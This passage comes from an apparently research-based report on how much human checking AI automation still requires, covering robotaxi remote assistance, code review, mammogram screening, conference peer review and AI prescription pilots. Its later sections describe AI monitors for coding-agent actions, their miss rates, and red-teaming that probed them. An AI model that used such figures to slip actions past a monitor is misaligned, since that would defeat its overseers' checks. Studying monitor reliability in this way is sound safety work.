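Zoox replied that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if they have too much to do, can call in more of them, pass requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. A shortage of remote staff can therefore limit the number of rides, as in the economic models where a scarce human task limits output.

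### Waymo's remote helpers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is about one helper for every 43 vehicles, and about 340 miles for each hour a helper worked.

Filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the 70 posts need about 300 people, or nearly 340 allowing for holidays and training. Aurora's rota gives a similar ratio. Its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, so they average 42 hours and four people can cover one post.

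The ratio of 43 overstates how many cars each helper supports at once, because some of the fleet is always parked, charging or under repair. Herger counted about 200 cars at one depot at 2:30 p.m. (*Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, 2026).

Waymo's mileage gives a better estimate. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 an hour. If the cars average 15 to 20 miles an hour in city traffic, between 1,200 and 1,600 are moving at any time, or 17 to 23 for each helper. That is still far more than the five to seven cars people could comfortably watch in Bogg and Birrell's experiment. Waymo's helpers can support more cars because they only answer requests, which typically take a few seconds each.

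Human drivers would have to fill 1,200 to 1,600 posts around the clock to cover the same miles. That would take 5,000 to 6,700 full-time drivers working 40 hours a week, or 1.7 to 2.2 for each car in the fleet, without counting time parked between passengers. Waymo employs about one remote helper for every ten cars. Counting only these helpers, automation removes about 95% of the labour, but most of the support work falls outside remote help.

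### How many people Cruise needed per car

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a much larger support staff for its size. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for each of its 400 cars, and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Some later accounts took this to mean that 1.5 people helped drive each car. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026), for example, describes each taxi as assisted by 1.5 workers.

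Cruise's figures make that reading unlikely. The company said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said assistants were helping a car 2% to 4% of the time, and a spokesperson said this happened every four to five miles, as Gizmodo reported. At 15 miles an hour, a car covers that distance in 16 to 20 minutes, so each session would have lasted about 20 to 50 seconds.

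These figures also imply that Cruise's assistants, with 15 to 20 cars each, would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time. One assistant could in principle handle 25 cars if each needs help 4% of the time, or 50 if each needs it 2% of the time. But the queueing model of machine repairs shows that some idle time is unavoidable if cars are to get help quickly.

If Cruise's ratio refers to assistants on duty around the clock, the company would have employed about 0.21 to 0.28 assistants per car, less than a fifth of its 1.5 operations workers per car.

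| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per remote helper on duty | 15–20 | 43, or 17–23 cars in motion |
| Remote helpers employed per 100 cars | 21–28 | about 10 |
| All operations workers per 100 cars | 150 | not disclosed |

If Cruise's cars had been as busy as Waymo's, its 1.5 operations workers per car would have been only slightly fewer than the 1.7 to 2.2 drivers needed to do each car's work. A robotaxi company may therefore save little labour even when each remote assistant looks after many cars. But Cruise was a young service, and some of its staff may have been needed only to get it started.

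### Cleaning, charging, repair and recovery

Waymo told Markey that its remote helpers were a "relatively small portion" of the staff supporting its fleet. It also listed mechanics, electricians, cleaners and other service staff, security guards, facilities managers, supervisors, professional drivers who test the technology, and builders who construct depots. Much of the drivers' and builders' work is start-up labour.

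Waymo said it was creating "thousands of jobs" in America but did not give a number for each type of job. Other companies employ many of these workers. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contractor who had worked at several of Waymo's San Francisco depots. According to Guillaud's summary, workers like this update, clean and retrieve the cars.

Better driving software can reduce only some of this work. It can cut requests for help and, by preventing crashes, some repairs. But passengers will leave just as much mess however well the car drives, and the car will need charging just as often if it drives the same distance.

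The need for recovery work can also rise suddenly. On 4 July 2026, fireworks and traffic jams disrupted Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Guillaud writes that many of the cars ran out of battery in the jams and made the traffic worse. Remote helpers can advise a car on how to get around an obstacle, but they cannot recharge a flat battery. If Waymo wants to clear its cars quickly on such days, it needs recovery crews who have little to do on most other days.

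Waymo's total support staff is therefore uncertain, but Cruise's figures give a rough upper estimate. Excluding remote assistants, Cruise had about 1.2 to 1.3 operations workers per car. If Waymo needed the same number, plus one remote assistant for every ten cars, it would have about 1.35 support workers per car, or roughly 4,000 for its February 2026 fleet.

Waymo's claim of thousands of jobs gives a lower estimate of about two-thirds of a job per car, if "thousands" means at least 2,000. Compared with 1.7 to 2.2 drivers per car, these estimates imply that automation saves between 20% and 70% of the labour. Both ends of that range are probably too low because a conventional taxi fleet also needs mechanics and cleaners. Even so, the saving is clearly smaller than the ratio of 43 cars per helper suggests.

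### Whether the ratio improves as fleets grow

Waymo says that its cars make fewer requests for remote help per mile than they used to, and that it expects this trend to continue. It adjusts the number of remote staff accordingly. This would allow the fleet to grow faster than the remote staff, but Waymo has not said how much the request rate has fallen.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. If other kinds of interaction had stayed equally common per mile, total interactions per mile would have fallen by 89%. But Motional did not report the total, and the obstacle share could also have fallen because other interactions became more common.

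Waymo's 43 cars per helper is more than twice Cruise's 15 to 20, but the figures may not be comparable. If Cruise counted only the cars on the road, the equivalent figure for Waymo would be 17 to 23, barely higher. The companies' services also differ, so even a clear difference would not prove that the ratio improves as a service ages.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Bloomberg's figures for each city, cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,800 cars in September. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives a total of 4,000 to 4,500 by October. At February's ratio of helpers to cars, Waymo would have needed 93 to 105 helpers on duty by then. If it still had only 70, each would have covered 57 to 64 cars.

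The number of cars may also be a poor guide to the amount of work. Herger estimates that Waymo provided about 4 million rides a month by September, or about 35 per car per day, up from 19 in February. The estimate is doubtful because it assumes cars everywhere are as busy as those in the San Francisco area. But if cars became that much busier, the same number of cars per helper would mean nearly twice as many rides per helper.

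Expansion into new cities can offset improvements in how often robotaxis need human help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they cannot handle as Waymo moves into more cities. A car may need little help in Phoenix but much more in a city with different weather or road layouts. The average escalation rate could therefore stay the same for years, even if the rate fell steadily in every city.

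Pressure to handle requests quickly could also lead to mistakes. Waymo assesses its remote helpers on speed as well as accuracy. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote helper gave the car incorrect information. The cause of the helper's mistake is unclear, but preventing such errors could require more training, a second check or fewer cars per helper, all of which would add support labour.

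Remote assistance could eventually become a very small part of the work, while cleaning, charging and repair continue to grow with the number of rides. Some former drivers may move into the remaining jobs. Aurora has already retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistants. But a company that needs only one remote assistant for every ten cars can offer that job to only a few of the drivers it no longer needs.

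## Checking work that AI produces in offices, software and medicine

Robotaxis need people to clean, charge and repair them, but most of the human work that remains when an AI system writes reports or computer code is checking the results. Employers seldom record how long this checking takes, because the people who do it usually also produce some of the work. The evidence therefore comes from job descriptions, records of who reviewed what, and a large medical trial.

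### Occupations that produce and occupations that judge

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work into execution, which means producing a first version of something, such as a draft, a calculation or a program, and evaluation, which means judging whether it is right. Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. An occupation's execution share is the average score of its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

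The execution share does not measure how routine a job is. Surgery counts as execution even though it is complicated, while proofreading is fairly routine but counts as evaluation. To check the model's scores, Gan had four people rate 200 of the descriptions. Their ratings differed by 24 points on average, so the distinction is not sharp, but the model predicted their consensus better than individual raters did.

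Between 2022 and 2025, white-collar occupations that were one standard deviation more execution-heavy than average grew about one percentage point a year more slowly. The difference was about as large between 2016 and 2019, before generative AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. The difference is mostly between broad groups of occupations, such as office support and healthcare, and largely disappears among similar jobs.

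Gan tested for an effect of AI by comparing the same occupation across sectors. If AI replaces execution, an execution-heavy occupation should do worse in sectors that use more AI. This was true on one measure of AI use, the share of firms in a sector that already used AI in 2017. In sectors where that share was one standard deviation higher, the growth gap between 2022 and 2025 was half a percentage point a year wider.

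This result is fragile. The estimate for 2016 to 2019 was slightly larger, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A second measure, the share of workers at firms that used AI, showed almost no effect in any period. Sectors that use AI also use a lot of other software, and when Gan accounted for that, the estimated effect of AI changed sign. A comparison of 198 narrower industries showed no clear effect between 2022 and 2025. This fits the conclusion of *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the shift towards verification is barely visible in labour-market data.

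Employment in evaluation-heavy occupations grew in absolute terms as well as a share of total employment. Between 2022 and 2025, it grew by an average of about 7% in those with low AI use and between 3% and 4% in those with high AI use. Execution-heavy occupations with high AI use were the only group to shrink, by about 5%. But rising demand for healthcare, education and management could explain the growth in evaluation-heavy occupations without any contribution from AI.

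Jobs are also a poor measure of how much checking people do. Gan's scores are based on 2021 task descriptions, so a programmer who now spends most of the day reviewing code still counts as someone who writes it. Similarly, the census did not record how weavers' work changed. Researchers need records of the checks themselves to find out whether people do more checking, and software projects keep such records.

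### Early coding assistants

A developer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone else reviews before adding it to the program. Most open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, handle pull requests on the website GitHub. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a developer types.

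The preview of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, supported only five programming languages, so *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compares contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects who worked in those languages with contributors who worked in others. After Copilot arrived, the most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits (saved changes to the code). The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework after submission, which suggests that each one took slightly more effort to get right.

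The extra reviewing was small, however. Experienced contributors had reviewed an average of 166 pull requests a year, so a 6.5% increase is about 11 more. Eleven reviews would hardly take as much time as the more than 160 commits a year they stopped making, so something else probably explains most of that fall. The evidence for the increase in reviewing is also fairly weak, since it was statistically significant only at the 10% level in the main comparison between experienced and other contributors. Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot.

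Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*. From June 2022, GitHub gave Copilot free to developers who maintained projects above a cut-off in a secret ranking. Hoffmann and colleagues compared developers just above the cut-off with those just below it, who were otherwise much alike. Among those with free access, coding's share of recorded activity rose by 5.4 percentage points (about 12%), and project management's share fell by 10 points (about 25%). Project management includes reviewing other people's pull requests, which developers with free access did less. They also moved to projects with fewer collaborators.

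The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Suppose a maintainer reviews 100 pull requests a month. Copilot then helps other people write more code, which raises the number to 120, but maintainers who have Copilot themselves prefer to write code and review only 110. Comparing them with maintainers on projects that Copilot has not reached would show an increase in reviewing, from 100 to 110. Comparing them with maintainers who lack Copilot but also receive the additional pull requests would show a decrease, from 120 to 110.

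Xu and colleagues made a comparison of the first kind, which bears more directly on whether automation increases the demand for checking. Hoffmann and colleagues show how developers respond when a tool makes coding easier, but their data do not show whether someone else did the reviews these developers gave up.

### Code written by agents

Copilot's first version completed lines of code while a developer wrote the rest. Coding agents can plan, write and submit a change themselves, which gives people much more to check. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

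The most detailed figures come from a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

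The table converts the study's percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests. It assumes that the percentages and the growth figures cover the same period.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, even though the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment, some of which may have taken only seconds. Reviews with a written comment rose by about two-thirds in total, but only slightly per reviewer. He and colleagues did not measure hours, so total reviewing time may have grown by much less than the number of reviews.

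To maintain its old standard of commenting on 39% of pull requests, the company would have needed 121 reviews with comments for 310 pull requests, nearly twice the 65 that people wrote. It relied on AI reviewers rather than hiring enough people to make up the difference. The AI reviewers examined about 84% of pull requests by the end of the period, up from about 19%.

It is unclear how much the missing reviews mattered. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so quality did not drop suddenly. But reversals are a sign of obvious mistakes, so this measure misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain later. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each review had more to cover.

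*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that losing these reviews does no harm. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain that only a person would find, while a person's time costs as much as before. Some companies already follow this principle, including StrongDM, which instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". If that policy is right, the old standard overstated how much checking software needs, and the company's shortfall was partly a saving.

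### What reviewers say

Code reviewers mostly report more pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare with the time before AI, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. One interviewee said that developers kept asking, "When do I do my own work?"

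The median developer in the survey spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. *The End of Code Review* gives the usual figure for large organisations as 10% to 15% of working hours, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week. The time spent on review may have increased, but Newman and colleagues surveyed only people who had recently commented on code, which leaves out developers who rarely review. They also had no measure of hours from before AI.

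Some of the pressure on reviewers comes from larger pull requests, and some from authors who do not understand what they submit. Among developers who reported a change in how well authors could explain their code, far more said it had got worse than better. This moves work from the author to the reviewer, who may be the first person to work out what an agent's code does. Authors who wrote code by hand had to understand it first, and reviewers could ask them about it.

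AI also makes parts of reviewing easier. More developers agreed than disagreed that pull requests now came with enough explanation of their context, and 78% of those who had used AI to review thought it improved the quality of their reviews. Yet developers who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy load leads people to adopt the tools, which would hide some of the benefit.

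Easier reviewing may also attract more submissions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and had about 14% more comments to handle on each. Contributors had responded to the new reviewer by submitting more code. This scale effect in the demand for checking outweighed any time the tool saved per request, at least in the number of items maintainers handled.

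Besides formal review, developers also supervise their own agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers direct agents for about 40 minutes each and identified seven stages. A developer plans the task, monitors the agent, waits for it, reviews the result, teaches it by giving corrections, fixes some things by hand, and updates the standing instructions for next time. Only fixing code by hand is the developer's old frontline job.

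The study's participants still had titles such as developer, data analyst or product manager, so an employment count would not show this supervision as added support jobs. The waiting resembles the idle time of an attendant who looks after a few machines. A developer can fill it by starting a second agent, but then has two sets of results to review.

### Queues are not jobs

When output grows faster than checking, an organisation can add checking hours, let the work wait, check it less carefully or accept less of it. Only the first of these increases support labour. A long queue shows that people want more checking than they are getting, but not that anyone has been hired to do it.

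*Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where the number of merged pull requests rose from 45 to 129 a week, while the median time from opening to merging rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours. Multiplying these rates by these times gives a rough estimate of the queue, which would have grown from less than one open pull request at any moment to about 17. The company changed its testing and merging procedures during the same period, so slower human reviewing may account for only part of the delay. Even if slower reviewing caused all of the delay, reviewers could have worked the same hours as before.

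Reviews can also take longer even as more code skips review. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, compared each of its customers' periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests went through with no review. Faros has a commercial interest in the subject, but He and colleagues found a similar pattern, with reviews of AI-written code taking about 20% longer and a growing number of changes having no human reviewer.

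As people adapt to AI, they may begin to check its work as much as they check other people's. In public projects on GitHub, agents' pull requests still receive less review than those written by people, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the gap has been narrowing. The project records show whether a review took place, but not how closely anyone read the code.

### Mammograms and radiologists

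Medicine provides the clearest case of AI reducing the time spent on checking. In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram independently. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10, guided by the AI's marks.

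Lång and colleagues (2023) reported the trial's first results in *The Lancet Oncology*. The trial had randomly assigned about 80,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Radiologists carried out 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the standard group, a reduction of 44%. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, so detection did not fall. A follow-up in *The Lancet* (2026) also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

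At 50 readings an hour, the reduction in readings would save about 740 hours of reading time across 40,000 women. The saving could be smaller if the remaining mammograms take longer to read.

Two features of screening made the saving possible. The AI took over part of the checking, whereas a coding agent produces new work for someone else to check. The number of mammograms also depends on how many women the programme invites, so faster reading did not increase it. A software company has no such limit on how much code it can request.

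Demand for radiologists has not fallen, even though each mammogram needs less reading. Mousa (2025), writing in the magazine *Works in Progress*, reports that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

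If AI cut all reading by the 44% seen in the Swedish trial, a radiologist with that division of time would save about 16% of their hours. A 19% rise in the number of patients would use up the saving if other tasks grew in proportion. Few hospitals have automated reading to that extent, so the present shortage mostly reflects growth in scanning and is weak evidence of how AI will affect the number of jobs. Hospitals may also be reluctant to take the full saving if doctors lose skills by relying on AI, as a disputed study of colonoscopy suggests.

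### Scientific papers

Academic publishing depends on volunteers to check papers, so checking can increase greatly without creating jobs. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, publishes its reviews, and Gan uses them to compare the number of papers with the effort spent reviewing them.

| ICLR | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 1,565 | 19,474 |
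| Reviews written | 4,764 | 75,859 |
| Reviews per paper | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Average words per review | 404 | 439 |

Total checking rose about 16-fold, and each paper received slightly more of it than in 2019. If a review takes four hours, reviewers' time grew from the equivalent of about 11 full-time jobs to about 170. Nearly all of this increase came from growth in the number of papers, as when an industry's output expands while its support intensity stays about the same. AI is only one reason for the growth in papers, since the field was already expanding quickly before language models could help write them.

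ICLR found the additional reviewers partly by requiring, from 2025, that every submission have an author registered to review. There are some signs of strain. Reviews have become shorter since 2022, when they averaged 507 words, and reviewers rate their own confidence slightly lower than in 2019. Gan cannot tell how much of this is due to volume, because the rules and the mix of reviewers also changed.

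The number of area chairs, who read the reviews and recommend a decision, grew more slowly than the number of submissions. Each chair handled an average of 11.6 submissions in 2024 and 14.1 in 2025. The conference would have needed 22% more chairs in 2025 to keep the 2024 ratio. Each chair either worked longer or spent less time on each paper, but the ratio alone does not show which.

Other organisations have tried to reduce the work that reaches their checkers. Xu and colleagues note that the software project cURL in January 2026 stopped paying people who reported security flaws, after useless AI-generated reports had taken up its reviewers' attention. GitHub now lets projects limit the number of open pull requests from outsiders or turn pull requests off.

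arXiv, the online archive where many scientists post papers before peer review, adopted a similar limit. Its volunteer moderators do not review papers in full, but they check that each one belongs in the archive. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and on 1 October arXiv restricted each person to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called this a stopgap. Times Higher Education (2026) reported that submissions nevertheless rose to 42,152 that month, then a record. The cap limits how much each person can submit, but not how many people do so.

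## How many people the oversight of AI would need

Code reviewers and arXiv's moderators already had their jobs when AI increased the amount they had to check. But an organisation that builds an oversight workforce from scratch has to decide how many people to hire. That number depends mainly on how often the AI's work goes to a person for review, which is largely the organisation's choice.

### A staffing formula

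Let *A* be the number of tasks the AI completes in a day, *r* the escalation rate, *t* the minutes a reviewer spends on each escalated case, and *H* the productive minutes in a reviewer's day. The number of reviewers needed each day is

*N* = *A* × *r* × *t* / *H*.

Suppose AI agents complete a million tasks a day and send 1% of them to human reviewers, who spend 10 minutes on each and have six productive hours a day. The 10,000 cases take 100,000 minutes, so the organisation needs about 278 reviewers at work each day. If it operates every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, it has to employ about 460.

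That is a small number of reviewers compared with the number of people needed to do the agents' work. If each task would have taken a person half an hour, a million tasks would occupy about 83,000 people for a day, or 300 for every reviewer. Waymo can similarly run 43 cars per remote helper because most of its cars need no help at any given moment. Reviewing would cancel the saving only if it took an average of half an hour across all tasks, including the 99% that nobody reviews.

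The table shows how the number of reviewers changes with the other quantities.

| Case | Tasks per day | Escalation rate | Minutes per case | Reviewers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1% | 10 | 278 |
| Escalation falls tenfold | 1 million | 0.1% | 10 | 28 |
| Volume also rises tenfold | 10 million | 0.1% | 10 | 278 |
| Volume rises tenfold, escalation falls fivefold | 10 million | 0.2% | 10 | 556 |
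| Volume rises tenfold, escalation falls tenfold, cases take twice as long | 10 million | 0.1% | 20 | 556 |

The workforce therefore grows if the number of tasks rises faster than the escalation rate falls. If the number of tasks doubles every year and the escalation rate halves every two years, the workforce grows by 41% a year, from 278 to about 1,570 after five years. If tasks double every two years and the escalation rate halves every year, it shrinks to about 49 over the same period. The last row allows for the problem Canale describes, that the cases left for people are harder than average.

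An escalation rate is also hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it counts actions or tasks. An agent may take 50 separate actions to complete one task. If it escalates 1% of its actions, about 40% of its tasks will involve at least one escalation, and a million tasks will produce 500,000 cases, compared with 10,000 if it escalated 1% of its tasks. At 10 minutes each, those 500,000 cases would need nearly 14,000 reviewers a day.

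Spot checks of work that the AI did not escalate add to the total. If reviewers spent three minutes on each of a random 1% of the million tasks, the organisation would need another 83 people. It would also need some spare staff, as in the queueing model of machine repairs, though a team of several hundred needs proportionately fewer than a small one.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Regulators can lower the escalation rate in stages as an AI system builds up a record. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

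Reviewing a prescription afterwards takes about as much labour as approving it beforehand. The patient gets the treatment sooner, but a mistake can reach them before a doctor sees it. The number of reviews falls only when doctors check a sample of prescriptions instead of all of them. Nolla probably needs that reduction to make money, because its service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour, that pays for about two minutes of review a month.

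Nolla also limits the number of difficult cases by narrowing the task. The AI can select only from preapproved treatments, does not prescribe oral medicines and does not handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients with severe acne still need a doctor, but the escalation rate excludes them because they never enter the system. A low rate may therefore partly reflect which cases the AI is allowed to attempt.

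Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has more precise rules. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

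If each patient asks for one renewal, the first 10,000 patients would require about 1,700 to 2,100 reviews, or 17% to 21% of renewals. The first 100,000 would require about 6,200 to 11,100, or 6% to 11%. The share reviewed falls as the early reviews become a smaller part of the total, but it cannot fall below the 5% to 10% that physicians sample. These figures exclude cases that the AI, the patient or a pharmacist refers to a doctor. Pharmacists can refer any renewal that worries them, so people whom Doctronic does not employ do some of the checking.

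If reviewers check a fixed percentage of renewals, the number of reviews grows in proportion to the number of renewals. A fixed number of reviews is enough if the aim is only to measure the AI's error rate, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the total number of renewals. Estimating a 3% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 reviews, whether the AI has handled 100,000 renewals or 10 million.

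However, sampling corrects few individual mistakes. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that physicians agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommendations at first and 97% after a second review. If the remaining 3% were all mistakes, 100,000 renewals would contain 3,000 of them, and a sample of 5% to 10% would find only 150 to 300. Yesil also points out that agreement shows only that the AI followed the protocol, so patients could still be harmed.

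Moving to lighter review may take longer than planned. About three months after Doctronic's launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but said it needed more time to judge the system. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in April. At that point the AI might have shortened a doctor's work on each renewal, but it had not removed any reviews.

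### How people oversee coding agents

People who use coding agents can lower the escalation rate themselves by changing a setting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examines this in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user told it not to. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

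Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping). Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It did not measure how long people spent approving or monitoring, so experienced users may not spend less time on supervision. If they watch the agent continuously, they can run only a few agents at once, like the people who watched simulated cars.

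Anthropic's own staff needed to intervene less as the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. With that drop, total interventions fall only if the number of sessions grows by less than 64%. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The intervention and user figures cover different people and months, so they do not give a total, but they suggest that usage can grow faster than the need for intervention falls.

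Harder tasks can push the escalation rate back up, as expanding to new cities can for robotaxis. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so giving a better agent harder work would offset some of the reduction in escalations.

An organisation can also choose which actions to escalate by how much damage they could do. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people spent 10 minutes reviewing each of those, a million actions a day would need 222 reviewers, compared with nearly 28,000 if they reviewed every action. But software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions, and programmers can undo most changes to code. Agents that make payments or treat patients would probably take irreversible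 actions more often.

### AI that checks AI

By August 2026 Anthropic had decided to replace most of these approvals with an AI check. In auto mode, a separate AI model examines each potentially risky action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, often by reflex.

Anthropic tested how well people review commands by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Each session included a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People also got worse during a session, as they did in Mackworth's clock test, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

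Having people review every command in addition to the AI check would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, 943 instead of 937. The AI check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those.

The experiment probably understates what careful reviewers can do. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and approving commands distracted them from their main task. Someone employed to review actions, with several minutes for each, might catch far more. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

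People seem to pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Human oversight may therefore achieve more per hour if people review plans and leave individual commands to the AI check.

#### The price of fewer false alarms

An AI check lowers the escalation rate only if it raises few false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of such a check, which had two steps. A fast filter screens each action and blocks anything suspicious. A slower check then reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as safe.

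The table gives Anthropic's error rates for the filter alone and for the two steps together. The last row shows the result of the staffing formula, assuming a person spends two minutes on every false alarm.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Reviewers per million harmless actions | 472 | 22 |

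Adding the slower check would cut the number of reviewers by 95%, but more dangerous actions would get through. The estimates of missed actions are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

Catching the extra dangerous actions with human labour would be very expensive if such actions are rare. Suppose 100 in every million actions are dangerous. The filter alone would miss about seven of them, and the two steps together would miss 17. To catch the other ten, people would have to review 81,000 more harmless actions, which would take 450 reviewers a full day. They would also have to recognise the ten dangerous actions, most of which the testers in Anthropic's experiment would have approved.

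Claude Code's auto mode refers few blocked actions to people. When an action is refused, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. It asks the user to take over only after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic therefore handles most false alarms with computing power instead of labour. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and describes auto mode as a poor replacement for careful review of important infrastructure.

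People still have to design the check, but that work does not grow with the number of actions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the auto mode check and recommending improvements. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement applied to every later session, so a few specialists achieved what would have taken a very large number of routine reviewers.

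In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when people stop supervising each step, the work of verification moves into the software around the agent. Someone has to set permissions, decide where the agent must stop, check results independently and repair mistakes. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly described how to record what an agent does. Only six clearly showed where someone or something could stop it, and only four showed that the checker was independent of the agent. Independence matters because a second AI check, like a second human observer, adds little if it misses the same mistakes as the first. Companies may have controls they do not publish, so these counts are better evidence about disclosure than about practice.

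#### Where AI can replace expert judgement

AI and other software can replace more human checking when the standard of correctness is exact. For example, mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant check every logical step. A referee may need months to check a long proof by hand. With a computer-checked proof, people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, and judge whether the result is interesting. This removes most of the checking labour per proof, whether a person or an AI found the proof.

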